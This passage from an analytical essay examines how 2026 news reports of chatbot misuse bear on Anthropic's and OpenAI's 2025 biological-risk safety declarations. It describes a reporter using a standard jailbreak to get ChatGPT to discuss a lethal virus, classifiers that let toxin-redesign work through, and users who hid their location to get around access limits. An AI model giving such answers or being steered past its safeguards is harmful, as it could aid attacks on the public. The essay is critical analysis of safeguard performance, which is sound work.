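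At first, only American organisations could get Mythos 5.1. Quick works at the University of Birmingham in England, so he could not have used the programme when he asked about saponin. Anthropic had also opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but biologists and chemists with one would still be limited to its Opus models. By November, life scientists could apply to use the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though the company still gave access only to vetted organisations.

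Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar system with three levels. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions from almost everyone, answer a middle group for verified researchers, and answer everything else for anybody. Under this scheme, vetting solves only part of the problem, because people should be able to ask basic questions, such as what a *k*-mer is, without proving their identity. Vetting would also do little for independent researchers if a company vets only organisations.

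### What the polls measured

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people whether they had heard of or believed Anthropic's or OpenAI's declarations. The closest is a survey in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress. The polling firm Bullfinch Group questioned 2,000 adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025, about a month after the launch of GPT-5.

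The pollsters asked whether people thought anyone might use AI dangerously within a few years, giving the examples of blackmailing users and developing "biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons". Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure.

This result is weak evidence of concern about biological weapons. Someone who worried only about blackmail would have answered yes, as would someone who thought an attack was possible but extremely unlikely. The question's examples also prompted people to think of dangers they might not have raised themselves. The question happens to combine the two stories that came out of the Claude Opus 4 launch, but the survey doesn't show whether any respondents had read either.

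Other polls measured worry about AI in general. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 20 to 23 March 2026 and found that 66 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. A week later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and that trust in it remained low. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce jobs, so fear of job losses, rather than of weapons, could explain much of the concern.

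## Did the misuse reports of 2026 change how the declarations were read?

In 2026 reporters began to learn what people had actually asked AI models, whereas in 2025 they could only describe what the models might help someone do. In April scientists gave the New York Times transcripts of dangerous conversations with chatbots. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. In September Anthropic described five cases of working scientists using Claude for research that worried the company.

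The misuse reports shifted much of the worry from novices to trained people, and from the models' abilities to the safeguards the companies had promised. They did not show that the models of 2025 could help a novice make a weapon.

### April: transcripts from the testers

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* drew on more than a dozen conversations. Most of the people who supplied them were experts AI companies had hired to look for catastrophic risks. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said an unreleased chatbot he tested in the summer of 2025 told him how to alter a pathogen and release it in public, and answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the company. It later added some safeguards, which he considered inadequate.

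Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Another scientist, who asked not to be named, asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist thought the instructions contained errors but could still have helped an attacker significantly.

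These people are a poor test of novice uplift, because they knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. The transcripts also don't show what the same person would have found with a search engine. The newspaper's own experiment came a little closer to the novice case. Its reporters used a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT discussed a lethal virus with them. The safeguards failed, but the experiment gives little evidence of whether a reporter could have made the virus.

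All three companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said that its biologists had found only public information in Esvelt's Gemini chats, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act. OpenAI said that one of the ChatGPT conversations did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

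OpenAI's reply is close to the wording of its own threshold. Eight months earlier, it had put GPT-5 under High safeguards because the model might "meaningfully help a novice". The two statements are compatible, since the reply is about a single conversation and the threshold is about everything a model could do for a person over weeks. Still, OpenAI was much more confident in its reply to the newspaper than in the system card.

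The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether a "do-it-yourself person" could take one apart and put it back together. The Times also cited research, partly funded by AI companies, that had results similar to those of the February laboratory trial.

But Palacios was worried about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the ideas for spreading disease "remarkably creative and realistic". So the specialists who doubted that text could make an amateur dangerous still saw a different danger from the one in the 2025 declarations.

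The investigation included one case of alleged criminal use. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. He is the closest match in any of the 2026 reports to the person Anthropic and OpenAI had described, because he had a technical education and was allegedly preparing a known poison to kill people. But OpenAI said, based on public reports, that he had looked for information already available online, and the article does not show that a chatbot helped him more than an ordinary search would have.

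Esvelt had helped stage a similar demonstration in 2023, when ChatGPT told him which materials to buy for a dangerous pathogen and a colleague carried the unassembled pieces into a White House meeting. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with that scene and presents the Times investigation as the next instalment. But if a chatbot could produce such an alarming result in 2023, alarming transcripts cannot show that the models of 2025 had crossed a threshold that earlier ones had not.

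Some retellings made the investigation sound more certain. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* kept the companies' replies and the Swiss watch, but said that several experts considered the risk "no longer theoretical". The Times had quoted nobody saying that, and had reported that most experts still thought a major catastrophe unlikely. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, wrote that developers denied any meaningful increase in an "untrained person's" ability to do harm, whereas OpenAI had said "someone's". That change narrowed the denial back to novices, although the specialists were mainly concerned about people with training.

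The investigation gave vivid examples to people who saw the declarations as cause for alarm, but it never mentioned ASL-3 or OpenAI's High designation. Readers who remembered those designations would have learned more about how often the safeguards failed than about whether the companies had been right to activate them.

### July: hundreds of questions about poisons and weapons

The Wall Street Journal's investigation was about users rather than testers. Pearl (2026) reported in the Gizmodo article *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the Journal had talked to current and former employees of the big AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. A high-school student could follow some of ChatGPT's answers. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of them "deadly accurate".

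OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. This matters when comparing the story with the declarations, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only mass harm. OpenAI should stop someone who wants to poison one person, but a model well below the framework's High threshold could help that person.

The number is also hard to interpret. Pearl wrote that the hundreds of users asked "last summer", while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* spread the requests over the whole period since then, which would make the rate several times lower. The number includes only users whose requests were noticed, and they are a tiny fraction of the people who use ChatGPT.

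The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times noted in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026) that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got an equally detailed answer, and that the exact number of cases was not public. It also noted that nobody had established whether the users were preparing a crime or testing what the chatbot would say. One user had stated an intention to use a toxic substance against family members, though this could also have been part of a test.

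Readers could easily miss these distinctions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a website that monitors AI incidents, though it warns that the entries do not represent its official views. The site's AI-generated entry on the story, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), reported that chatbots "have been found to provide detailed and accurate instructions" for biological weapons and poisons. But the Journal's sources had judged only some of the answers accurate, and most of the questions were about poisons.

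Pearl was the most sceptical of those who retold the story. He pointed to a report that an armed group had taken a chatbot's advice on modifying motorcycles, and thought a reputable book would probably have been just as useful. In summary, he ranked "reliable books" as a greater danger than AI models for now. He worried more about cheap, downloadable models matching the best ones of 2025, perhaps within two years, because users can remove their safeguards. Steven Adler had raised the same fear after Anthropic's first declaration.

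### Banned, but not reported

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities. It said it refers a case to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. American law does not require it to report such cases, according to The Decoder.

One reasonable argument for this policy is that many people who ask about poisons are students, novelists, worried parents or people testing a chatbot. Reporting them all would expose many innocent users to the police and make the serious cases harder to find. But that argument is hard to apply to the user who talked about harming relatives, and OpenAI has not published enough about its standard for an outsider to tell why such a case did not meet it.

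The policy also affects how much protection the 2025 safeguards offered. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it listed notifying the police in extreme cases among its protections. An account ban is a weak substitute against a determined person, who can open another account or use another company's model. A ban also comes after the conversation, while OpenAI's monitors were supposed to block dangerous answers before users saw them. In these cases, some users evidently saw one.

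The Decoder reported that executives had told staff the models should not say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. This makes the failures look less accidental. The instruction is defensible on its own, and biologists who use Claude have complained loudly about its developer, which made the opposite choice. GPT-5's permissive results on the BioTIER test are consistent with the instruction, but they can't show whether it was the cause.

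The July report was the most damaging of the three for readers who had taken OpenAI's declarations as a safety procedure working as designed. They could still believe that the company had been right to be cautious about its models, but it had become harder to believe that ChatGPT's answers reflected that caution. OpenAI said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

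### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's risk rating?

According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and that OpenAI nevertheless "downgraded GPT-5's risk rating that fall". If this meant OpenAI had withdrawn its August declaration, that would be serious, because the public had heard about the designation and nobody had told them it was gone.

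OpenAI's system cards do not show it withdrawing the High designation. In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry. That November, it also treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model, as High in biology and kept the safeguards it used for GPT-5. It continued the designation for GPT-5.2 in December and still applied it to the models it released in August 2026.

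| Date | What OpenAI's documents or the Journal's report indicate |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI lowers GPT-5's rating, according to the Journal |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treated as High in biology |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2's reasoning model treated as High |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna treated as High, with test scores as the reason |

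The later cards don't disprove the Journal's account, however, because they cover later models and contain no reassessment of GPT-5. OpenAI may have lowered a separate internal rating while leaving the public designation unchanged. Or it may have concluded that GPT-5 was probably below High but left the safeguards on. That conclusion would not contradict anything OpenAI had published, since it had never found that GPT-5 was over the threshold.

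Lowering a precautionary rating isn't necessarily wrong. Anthropic had left itself the same option with Claude Opus 4, and people would learn very little from a rating that could never be lowered. The important questions are whether OpenAI had new evidence and whether it relaxed any safeguards as a result, and neither can be answered from the public record. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports a reply from OpenAI about the rating, only its general defence of its safety work.

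The reported timing counts against OpenAI, because staff were finding bad answers in the same months, an odd time to become less cautious. But until someone publishes the internal rating and the reasons for the change, it is safest to conclude only that the Journal reported a downgrade inside OpenAI and that the company publicly continued to treat its new models as High.

### September: five cases from Anthropic

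On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published its own evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons work. The evidence appeared in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a long report that also covered hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private business to publish such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

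| Case | What the scientist was working on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A funding application for research that would make a virus more dangerous, planned for a military institute | The classifier blocked the requests, but Claude later edited some of the project's written work |
| 2 | Experiments on how an animal virus adapts to new hosts | The classifier kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
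| 3 | A funding application about how certain viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| 4 | A collection of natural toxins and a system for redesigning them, with new medicines as the stated aim | The classifier largely let the work through |
| 5 | The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The classifier largely let the work through |

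Anthropic had concealed the users' identities partly because they were working scientists, and it wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same experiments could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about the work, which is suspicious, but scientists also hide details from competitors. Most of the users had hidden their location to get access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in their countries.

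The bans are weaker evidence of weapons work than they sound. In the fourth and fifth cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, so it did not have to decide what the research was for.

All five were professionals with access to laboratories, whereas ASL-3 had been built to stop amateurs from making known weapons. Anthropic explained that its classifier let the toxin research through for that reason. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold in May 2025. The absence of amateurs doesn't show that the threat was imaginary either, because the classifiers may have discouraged them, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

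The second case offers a small check on one of the 2025 decisions, because one of the weak models the researcher used was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had kept at ASL-2. Anthropic estimated that, over several weeks and thousands of messages, the researcher gained little beyond help with analysing data, planning and editing. That is consistent with the original decision, though Anthropic was assessing its own model, and an expert has less to gain from basic help than a novice does.

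Anthropic also wrote that tests had "clearly" put its 2025 models "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous research. This did not retract its May 2025 declaration, which was about novices, not experts, though someone who remembered that declaration might think it did.

### "Bad actors" or scientists?

Reporters had to describe people whose purpose nobody knew. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* probably gave the fairest short description by calling them scientists and putting "possible" before "biological weapons development" in the headline.

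The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), was more accusing. It opened with the terms "bad actors" and "malicious activity" and applied both to the biological research. The reporter later explained that the research in the first case could also lead to vaccines and treatments, but she left out Anthropic's statement that it was not alleging harmful intent. She did quote enough of the company's passage about older models for a careful reader to see that it distinguished sophisticated users from novices.

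In the Axios article *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) kept the most important caveats. They wrote that intent was difficult to determine and quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Their opening was weaker. They began with that week's warnings about AI destroying humanity, and told readers that people were already using models in "dangerous bioscience experiments".

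Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz of The New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Volz reported this uncertainty in his second paragraph, although his first had called the cases "potential plots". He also wrote that Anthropic's 2025 models were not yet able to help meaningfully with dangerous biological research. He left out the words "sophisticated user", which made a statement about experts seem to contradict the ASL-3 declaration.

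Other outlets were less careful. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not established in any of the five cases. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made much the same claim before explaining why vaccine research can look like weapons research. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* said that Anthropic "doesn't actually know" whether anyone was trying to make a deadly pathogen. It was also unusual in connecting the news to the warnings AI companies had been making for years before Anthropic "actually had to cut off" some users.

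The word "blocked", which CBS, the Associated Press and the Times all used, was misleading in a different way. Claude had done much of the work in three of the five cases, and in the first case the people Anthropic had banned were back within days. A reader of the headlines would have overestimated both how alarming the scientists' work was and how well Anthropic had stopped them.

Anthropic's disclosure of these failures is one reason to see the report as more than advertising, but the company also had commercial reasons to publish it. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn and that one of its researchers had resigned over safety two days earlier. The company also concluded that the safe way to offer advanced biology was through programmes for vetted users, which it was about to expand. The cases support that conclusion fairly well, since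 a classifier cannot determine a scientist's intentions, but Anthropic chose which cases to include.

The five cases also can't be used to estimate how many others Anthropic missed. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. That count is more informative than a handful of examples, but it includes only activity Anthropic could trace, so it would leave out users who hid their affiliations well.

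The two outside reviewers whom Volz quoted went further than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had briefly run the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the report supported concerns about "bad actors". Both had read the report before publication, but Volz does not say that either had seen the conversations behind it. Anthropic had seen them and would not call anyone a weapons developer.
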